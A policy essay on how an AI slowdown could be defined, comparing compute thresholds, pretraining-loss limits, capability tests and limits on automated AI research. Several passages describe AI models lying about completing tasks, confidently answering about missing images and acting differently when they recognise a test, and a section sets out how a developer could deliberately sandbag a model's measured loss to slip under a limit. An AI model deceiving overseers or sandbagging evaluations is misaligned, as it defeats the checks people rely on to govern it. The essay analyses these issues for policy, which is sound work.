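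| Rule | Line | What counts towards it | What happens above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | All training of the model, including private generated data | Duties to test, reduce risks and report |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Original run and later modifications | Duties to disclose and report, mostly for large companies |
| MIRI draft | 10²² FLOP | Any single training run | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
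| MIRI draft | 10²³ FLOP | A post-training run, for example on a model that predates the treaty | Ban |
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Any single training run | Ban |

For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft would require a company to get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site and to use only methods from an approved list. It also bans any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need about two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster could pass the lower threshold without being monitored but would struggle to exceed the upper one, above which runs are forbidden.

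Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's threshold below the compute used to train some existing models, such as V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships to meet its limits.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them set compute thresholds, and the level above which they would ban training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. All four are meant to prevent dangerous AI, so the spread mostly reflects uncertainty about how much compute a dangerous model needs.

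### A fixed cap allows more every year

Because of algorithmic progress, a fixed cap on training compute permits better models each year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which came out in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does much better on a standard test of general knowledge.

Estimates of the speed of this progress vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). This is a gain of about 2.7× a year, usually rounded to 3×. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho also counted post-training and better data. Ho's best guess was then 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up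 Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its figure on the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

If methods improve by a factor g each year, then after t years a run at the cap is worth

cap × gᵗ

in terms of the methods in use when the cap began. The table shows how many times more a company could get out of the same permitted run.

| Yearly improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
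| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2× | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3× | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 10× | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50× | 50 | 2,500 | 125,000 |

MIRI's draft may already have this problem. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods of mid-2025 in mind. If methods improved 10× a year over the sixteen months since, a run of that size today would match a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the older methods, seven times what DeepSeek used for V3. Even at 3× a year, it would match a run of more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

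A fixed cap would still slow progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs grow about 5× a year. If methods also improve 10× a year, the combined growth is 50× a year, and a cap reduces it to 10×. On a logarithmic scale, which suits steady multiplication, progress continues at about 59% of its old pace. If methods improve only 3× a year, it continues at about 41%. So a cap might roughly halve the pace, as long as methods keep improving at the same rate.

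A cap on the size of training runs might reduce the gains from better algorithms, because some methods help large runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides the best evidence. It compares Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of language model. In runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the same performance. At 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it needed 26 times as much, and if that trend continues, the ratio passes 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas may therefore have come from using a few old ones in ever larger runs. Ho finds this plausible but not conclusive, since the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the figures for larger runs are extrapolated.

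*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two models of how capability could respond to a cap on training compute. In the usual model, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute, so better methods always help. In an extreme alternative, better methods help only while A is smaller than T, so with T fixed, capability stops at T², however good the methods become. But training runs were growing, which may be why researchers found methods that suit large runs. Under a long-lasting cap, they might look for methods that suit small ones, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

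A cap on the size of training runs seems unlikely to stop progress completely, at least at first. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it put more post-training into a smaller model. A cap at GPT-4.5's training compute would not have prevented GPT-5. A regulator who translated the 2023 letter's phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" into FLOP would have the same problem.

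### What a limit on training runs leaves out

A company that can't do one large training run may be able to do many small ones. Read literally, MIRI's draft treaty applies its limits to each run separately, so a hundred successive runs of just under 10²² FLOP could add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of training to an old model without any approval. The treaty's technical body would presumably treat such a series as a single run once it noticed. The EU and California avoid this gap by adding up all the training a model receives. But once a model passes their thresholds, further training has no additional consequences, which is a weakness if the goal is a slowdown.

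*Beyond Training* (2026) surveys the existing rules and finds that they all depend on training compute and none imposes a duty for running the model. A company can therefore get better answers by having a model reason ten times as long about each problem, without increasing the compute that the rules count.

Inference is also much harder to monitor than training. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-authored the draft treaty, notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it may take only a few. He therefore wants governments to stop dangerous models from being trained at all. He would worry about a model that could automate AI research even if nobody trained anything larger, because it could find better algorithms through inference alone.

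A company can get around a limit on training by distilling a model that is already over it, which means training a small "student" model to imitate the larger "parent". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its parent's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the student's developer counts the compute used to train the student and to generate private training data for it with the parent, but not the compute used to train the parent. If the parent took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the student took 2 × 10²⁴, the student is well below the EU's threshold.

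This may not matter much for the AI Act, which separately regulates parent models that are on the market, but it matters more for a slowdown. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train by mid-2025, and the developers of many of them had released the parameters for anyone to download. A treaty could stop companies from training new parent models, but the old ones could still be used to train student models. MIRI's draft could limit this only by leaving distillation off its list of approved methods, and the list doesn't apply to runs below 10²² FLOP.

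The EU's compute total also leaves out exploratory research, even when it leads to more efficient training. Compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans" doesn't count, and neither do failed experiments or evaluations. That is reasonable for a law about the risks of particular models. But most of a frontier company's research compute goes to experiments, and a slowdown defined without them would not limit algorithmic progress.

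### How much compute do new ideas need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines whether a cap could slow that progress too. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used by the developers of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted how powerful the hardware was.

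Many of the 36 methods took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single modern chip could do in little more than a day. Nine of the methods took almost no compute, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check that the answers were still right without training a model. Some of those nine, such as methods for splitting a model across thousands of chips, did need a lot of hardware for a short time.

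Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. He considered two kinds:

- A cap on total operations, such as 10²¹ FLOP per researcher or company each month. That is about what one chip of the kind described earlier can do in a month.
- A cap on hardware, such as a maximum number of chips that anyone may own and use.

Even a very strict cap, set at the compute that trained GPT-2 (a 2019 model) or at eight H100s, would have stopped only about half of the 36 innovations. By Barnett's estimates, all 36 took less than the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's ban on training begins, and 24 took less than the 10²² FLOP at which monitoring begins. Those are totals for whole papers, so the individual training runs were smaller still. These estimates strengthen the case for MIRI's ban on research into better algorithms.

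Barnett describes some serious limitations of the study. It counts only reported experiments, and leaves out failed attempts and the work of proving that an idea still helps at full size. It covers pretraining but not post-training, and it can't include secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These gaps mostly make innovation seem to have needed less compute than it did. But researchers with little compute would probably use it more carefully, so a cap might stop even less innovation than the study suggests.

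A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed past advances and ran small tests of its own. It reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. This is easier to reconcile with Barnett's finding than it looks, because Barnett counted all innovations equally and measured the compute used in the first paper on each, while the Chicago team asked how much compute it took to show the value of the most important ones. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but its huge advantage over LSTMs appears only in large runs. A cap would probably let researchers keep having ideas but make it harder to tell which ones were worth using.

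Algorithmic innovations are also taking more compute to develop. Among those that took a noticeable amount, the total grew about 2.5-fold each year. If that continues to 2028, the typical one will need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might then slow algorithmic progress. A cap that would have done little in 2020 could therefore become useful for slowing progress, unless researchers find ways to develop the same ideas with less compute.

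### A filter that someone has to keep lowering

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly treat the number of operations as an easy way to pick out models that might be dangerous before anyone has trained them, not as a measure of danger. Regulators can then look more closely at those models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a threshold as an "initial filter", and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) makes a similar case. A threshold used this way doesn't have to be exact, because if it catches a harmless model, the developer only loses some time.

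Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is above the training-compute threshold can present evidence that it doesn't match the most advanced models, and the European Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold or add other tests as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, the state's technology department may advise legislators on redefining which companies the law covers, according to an Assembly analysis of the bill.

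*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker as calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A threshold that officials can change avoids part of this criticism because it isn't hard-coded. But it is less useful for defining a slowdown if crossing it only starts an inspection, because the inspectors then determine how fast anyone may go. They need some other standard for deciding whether a model may go ahead.

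Updates to the size threshold may also go in the wrong direction. The EU's category covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission says this doesn't mean a fixed level of capability. As ordinary models get bigger, officials will have a reason to raise the threshold so that it still covers only the most advanced ones. A slowdown would need them to lower it instead, and keeping the best permitted model equally capable would mean lowering it every year by as much as methods improve.

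Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a compute threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto. Inspectors would monitor permitted training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, partly to see how fast AI methods were improving despite the treaty.

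The compute threshold can only fall so far. If it fell 10× a year, it would drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in two years, and 16 chips can do that much computation in a week. At 3× a year, the drop would take a little over four years. Below that, inspectors would have to find ever smaller groups of chips, and Barnett thinks compute limits would stop working altogether if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. This is his main reason for thinking that governments would need to restrict some research to make a slowdown last more than a few months.

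Officials would also have to know how much to lower the compute limit each year as training methods improve, and Ho's 80% range alone for that improvement runs from 2× to 50× a year. If they lower the limit threefold each year but methods improve tenfold, the best permitted run becomes about 3.3 times more effective every year, and much of the progress the slowdown was meant to prevent continues. If methods improve only twofold, the same schedule cuts what companies may build by a third each year, which is stricter than anyone agreed to. To tell which was happening, officials would have to test what the permitted models could do. Scher and colleagues say they would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but settled on compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

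## Can a slowdown be defined by what the models achieve?

A limit on what models can do would make many of the earlier disputes irrelevant. An auditor would not have to decide whether a faster kernel is product development, or whether an interpretability team is doing capabilities research, because the rule would apply only to the resulting model. A safety team's discovery would matter only if it made a model capable enough to exceed the limit. Such a limit is also close to what people mean by a slowdown. The AI Futures Project, for example, uses "pacing" to mean moderating when companies develop AIs above a specified level of capability.

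A limit on results also covers models that a limit on training runs would miss. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). A ban on training runs above California's threshold would have allowed all of these models.

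The difficulty is measuring the models. In November and December, OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief science officer publicly discussed which measurements a limit should be based on, and both published figures that their companies normally keep secret. OpenAI's main candidate was pretraining loss. Anthropic replied that loss alone would miss too much.

### Turning predictions into a number

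For a text of n tokens, the full formulas for the loss and perplexity introduced earlier are

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the correct first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the correct second token, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. Loss and "log-perplexity" are therefore the same number, as Raschka notes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026).

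Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the correct tokens in a four-token text. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, the loss, is 0.83, which gives a perplexity of 2.3. The one badly predicted token contributes more than two thirds of the total. Researchers measure loss on text held out from training because a model could otherwise achieve a low loss by memorizing the text.

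Loss also measures compression. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in less space, by giving shorter codes to the tokens with higher predicted probabilities. A token with probability p needs about log₂(1/p) bits, so a token at 50% takes one bit and a token at 1% takes nearly seven. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress in AI comes mainly from training better compressors, and that other techniques mostly make use of the intelligence this produces.

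### What OpenAI published and proposed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the post on 22 November. It gave the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on held-out code from the company's own software. Publishing these figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but Pachocki thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) sets the main figures beside the abilities that Pachocki linked to them. The perplexities in the table follow from the formula above.

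| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Associated abilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

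These differences look tiny for such large changes in ability. This is probably partly because much of any program, such as a closing bracket, is easy to predict, so the average changes little when a model gets better at the few tokens that require understanding the code.

Soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of around 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems began appearing one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in AI research, with a rapid series of fundamental improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027. He thinks work on alignment and monitoring would struggle to keep up. Extrapolating from recent models, he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them today.

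He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He expects these monitors to become less reliable. After meeting the milestone, developers would set another limit and milestone.

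Officials would have to keep lowering a limit on training compute as methods improve, but they could leave a limit on loss unchanged, which is a large advantage. If the loss limit were 0.70, a company that halved the compute needed to reach it would still not be allowed to go lower. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a similar argument from a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure, but preferred it to compute because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater efficiency. A limit on loss would have covered the gains from the Stanford group's H3 component, for example, as soon as someone used it to train a model with a lower loss.

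Pachocki named four difficulties himself. One is that companies measure loss on different texts, so OpenAI's figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's or Google's. The choice of text matters a lot, because any collection mixes many kinds of writing and a model may predict some much better than others. The benchmark in *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures models on 546 separate kinds of text.

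Loss also doesn't correspond to particular tasks. A regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.69 whether a model can design a virus or run a research project. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. This unpredictability makes it hard to justify one limit over another, though it is also an argument for stopping before the next unpredicted ability appears.

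Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect advances made outside pretraining. A model can do much better on a problem by reasoning through it at length, but its pretraining loss stays the same. Anthropic's reply was mainly about this.

Finally, nobody knows how low loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name a programmer chooses for a variable, so the floor must be above zero, and small steps near it may be large improvements. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.30, the same step would remove only about 17%. The developers could therefore be agreeing to a much bigger or smaller advance than they realised.

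### Seven times faster since February

Two days after the post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models. It plots loss against release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. The fitted loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times faster. It falls by almost 0.12 in the nine months after the breakpoint, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before it.

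The two slopes give different estimates of how soon a limit would matter. A company would go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the recent rate, but would take nearly three years at the old rate.

The sevenfold figure calls for some caution, partly because the recent slope covers less than a year. Cotra and Denain also left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out data set is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that the acceleration is an artefact but mentions another possible flaw. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer method produces fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for this, the later models' losses would look slightly worse than they should, and the chart would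 understate progress after GPT-4.

Ord also objected that OpenAI measured loss on code. Recent models train more heavily on code, so they may have improved faster on it than on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tested this on models whose parameters anyone can download. Losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated, and switching between them hardly changed the study's main result. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI's own models might behave differently.

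Loss leaves out some progress in AI capabilities, so even perfect measurements of it wouldn't show that capabilities began improving seven times faster in February. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but post-training and longer reasoning made the models far more capable in that time. Omitting this progress makes the early slope shallower, so the acceleration looks larger than it would on a measure that included it.

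### The same text, two different scores

On the day of OpenAI's post, David Manheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that a simple common limit would treat Anthropic unfairly. Every company has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Loss is averaged per token, so splitting the same text into more tokens lowers it.

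Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000-character passage. Both models assign the same probability to the passage as a whole, so the total loss is 200 for each. One company's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 320:

200 ÷ 250 = 0.80

200 ÷ 320 = 0.625

Under a common limit of 0.68, the first company could keep training and the second would already be in breach, even though both models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by characters instead of tokens solves this, because both models then score 0.20. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that their company had not made a specific proposal and that such an adjustment wasn't hard.

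They seem to be right about the mathematics, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind when comparing open models. Manheim's remaining complaint was that a company that wants a common standard shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the first version is unfair to them. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 applies to OpenAI's tokenizer and code, so a common limit would also need new figures that every company had measured on the same text.

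### Similar loss, different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, from the first Claude to its latest internal models, and called OpenAI's data a valuable contribution. Loss is an excellent research tool, in his view, and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he gave three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit:

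- Loss doesn't register what a model gains from reinforcement learning.
- A company can change its loss by adjusting how it trains the model or formats the test.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

He supported the first point with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The table gives the examples from Kaplan's post, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them. Each company measured loss on its own data, so the OpenAI and Claude losses aren't comparable.

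| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same as the next two | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | almost the same | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points but only 0.002 in loss. An agreed industry-wide loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Reinforcement learning can also produce gains with little compute. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares GPT-4o with o1, which was probably the same model with extra training in reasoning. The extra training likely used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, but together with longer reasoning it raised the score on a set of graduate-level science questions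 from 48% to 77%. A loss limit would also have missed InstructGPT's gains, because they too came from post-training.

Loss is still relevant to capability. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, even though OpenAI had not given GPT-4.5 the reasoning training that o3 received. With that training, it would probably have beaten o3. Kaplan thinks a model's loss indicates the least it is likely to be capable of, but not the most. A low loss is good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable, but regulators have more need of evidence that a model is safe to build, and a high loss is poor evidence of that.

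Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on pretraining loss would slow progress, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's capability score from its pretraining loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

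If the same is true of frontier companies, a cap on loss would at most cut the pace of progress roughly in half. A fixed cap on training compute would have a similar effect, based on the figures in the previous section. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to frontier companies, especially if post-training were the only way they were allowed to improve their models. They would then put more people and chips into post-training, which could make progress faster than he estimates. But developers of open models often learn from the outputs of stronger closed models. If a cap held back the closed models too, progress could be slower than he estimates.

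A loss limit could lead companies to build smaller pretrained models and train them with much more reinforcement learning. This might make models harder to trust, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not the model did the task properly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) acknowledges that reasoning models may learn in training to lie about having completed a task. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, its o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time. Anthropic also warned that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

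Kaplan would track three things together: a capability score that includes post-training, tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for models the public can't use. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan describes the evidence so far as preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is not yet a reliable science of alignment.

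Kaplan's reply says that a complete system would need to mitigate these drawbacks, which is milder than Faisal's summary that OpenAI's brake would not work. Pachocki had also asked for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and had listed the gap in post-training himself. They mainly disagree about whether to organise the limits around one measure. Pachocki wants to use loss because benchmarks stop being useful within a year or two, while Kaplan doesn't think any single measure is enough.

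### How a company could fail on purpose

Developers normally want good scores, but a limit would give them a reason to make their models look worse than they are. A common worry about cheating is that developers will train their models on the secret test text. They would then have no reason to do that, because it would lower the loss and bring the model closer to the limit.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could still be extremely capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

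An auditor would notice that immediately, but a company could be less obvious. Imagine a model with a loss of 0.65, which is past the window that worries Pachocki. The company trains it to give the correct token a probability of one in a million at one position in every hundred, perhaps wherever a certain rare formatting mark appears. Each of these positions contributes 13.8 to the total, so the measured loss is

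0.99 × 0.65 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.78

The model now seems weaker than the one that produced the mathematical results at 0.76, though it is as good as before at the other 99% of positions.

To detect such tricks, Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and examine the data. The auditors might also train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. In this example, a little training on ordinary text would probably bring the loss most of the way back to 0.65.

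It may be harder to agree on what counts as gaming. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in the middle of a text, because this produces a better model, even though its loss on ordinary next-token prediction could get worse. The company might also adopt an unusual tokenizer for good engineering reasons, or train on data that raises the loss in a way further training can't easily undo. Even an auditor who could read all the code would have to decide whether the company made such a change for legitimate reasons or to get around the limit. A limit on results was supposed to avoid the need to judge intentions.

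Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thought a company could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the company cares about. Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage was easy, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. Both may be right. A company that wants a poor benchmark score can have the model refuse or give wrong answers, whereas perplexity at least depends on every token of a long text.

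Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss despite these problems. They assess a simple version, in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss than today's best for at least the next few months. They think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test text. They are also not very worried that loss is detached from particular tasks or that its floor is unknown, because those problems make it hard to choose when to slow down, and the group believes the right time has already come.

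Their more serious concern is that post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems under the same cap. They conclude that a lasting slowdown would need other limits as well. But this limit can still be worth having if it doesn't crowd out better ones. They expect people to notice flagrant gaming, and the companies could then amend the standard.

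Under the limit, companies could also discover better training methods and save them for later, which would create an overhang. Larsen and colleagues would like the proposal much more if it also restricted the development of such methods, but that would again require classifying research. They also want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for.

### Testing capability directly

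A rule could limit scores on capability tests instead of loss. These scores reflect post-training and are easier to explain to a legislator. A regulator could even cap how many points they rise per year. Frontier models' scores on Epoch's index have risen by about 16.6 points a year, so a cap of eight would roughly halve that rate.

But a point on the index can represent different amounts of ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The statistical model behind the scale determines the size of each step. A gain of eight points could be a modest improvement one year and a dangerous one the next.

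A limit on AI's time horizon would have more intuitive units, because time horizons are measured in hours of human work. According to KIberblick, METR estimated in November that the length of task AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the industry would reach a limit set at twice the current level in less than four months.

Test scores also depend on the conditions of the test. As Epoch AI points out, a model can do much more with coding tools or web access than without them, and new tools don't require new training. A model that was under the limit in March could be over it in June because somebody wrote better software for it to use. A rule would have to specify the tools and the amount of reasoning allowed, and testers would have to repeat the test as the tools improved. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a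 test, which Pachocki expects to happen more often.

Even extensive testing may not show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's safety framework sets one for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Before releasing GPT-5, the company and its partners, including the British and American government AI institutes, spent 5,000 hours trying to get harmful results from it. OpenAI still had no definitive evidence that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had crossed the threshold, but decided to treat it as if it had. That was a reasonable precaution when it led to stronger safeguards, but if crossing the threshold had meant a ban, the company would have had a strong reason to decide that the model was still below it.

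The most awkward problem is timing. A company can calculate the compute for a training run before the run starts, but it can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists, so it has to build the model to find out whether it was allowed to. Timing is less of a problem for loss, because researchers can predict loss quite well from smaller runs and measure it during training. A company that had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 could end the run when the loss reached that level. Scores on practical tasks are much harder to predict, and they don't reflect a model's full ability until after post-training.

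Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) points out that Kaplan's post mentions an internal model with a capability score of 186.3, while the company's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. If governments had set a limit of 183 based on the public models, every product on the market would have complied, but Anthropic would already have been running a model above the limit internally.

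A company could reduce the risk of exceeding the limit by leaving a margin. If each new model tends to score about seven points more than the last, the company would have to stop seven points short of the limit, or test partly trained versions and accept that they may understate the final result. The rule would also have to specify what to do with a model that exceeds the limit. The company could delete it, or secure it and let only safety researchers use it, but until then someone could steal it. Blocking its public release would not be enough, because the company could still use it to write code and run experiments for its successor.

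## Can a slowdown be defined by how much of the research AI does?

The signers of the July 2026 statement wanted to pace "automated AI development". A rule based on that phrase would limit how much of the research AI systems do, whatever the research is for. A company might break the rule by having AI agents write a faster kernel, even though it could freely use the same kernel if an engineer had written it by hand.

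It makes sense to treat the two kernels differently, even though they speed up the next model equally, because the agents are part of a loop. Agents running on a better model write better kernels, and a company can start another thousand of them whenever it has the chips. Engineers take years to train and don't improve much from one model to the next. Limiting automation would therefore leave progress at roughly the speed people can manage by themselves, which isn't slow. OpenAI went from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in under three years with almost no help from AI agents. But if Amodei is right that progress has accelerated since the summer mainly because AI is doing more of the work of building its successors, a limit on automation would undo much of that acceleration.

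### What the automation figures measure

A regulator would first need to know how much of the research AI does now, and the answer depends on what one counts. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models did most of the programming at the leading AI companies, though four years earlier they could hardly produce one sensible line of code. By that account, these companies would already exceed a 50% cap on AI's share of the code. But writing code is only part of research, and producing most of the code doesn't necessarily mean doing most of the work. Compilers have produced nearly all machine code for decades, but that doesn't make programming automatic.

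OpenAI has also counted how long its agents run. In September its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, so by this measure agents did about three quarters of the work. Eight hours of running time count as a workday even if the agent makes no progress, and Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) objects that the figure doesn't count discoveries, successful experiments or better models.

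Counting decisions would show very little automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

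OpenAI's November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours. In March they had completed 23%. Success varied greatly between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

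In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the 46% is the share of delegated tasks that agents complete, not the share of research they do. In a hypothetical project that needs 100 hours of human work, a researcher hands 40 hours to agents. At a 46% success rate, the agents save 18.4 hours. If the researcher needs 15 minutes to check each delegated hour, checking adds 10 hours, and the project takes 91.6 hours instead of 100. The work is only about 9% faster, even though the agents completed nearly half of what they were given. The benefit could also be larger, since researchers can have agents try ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

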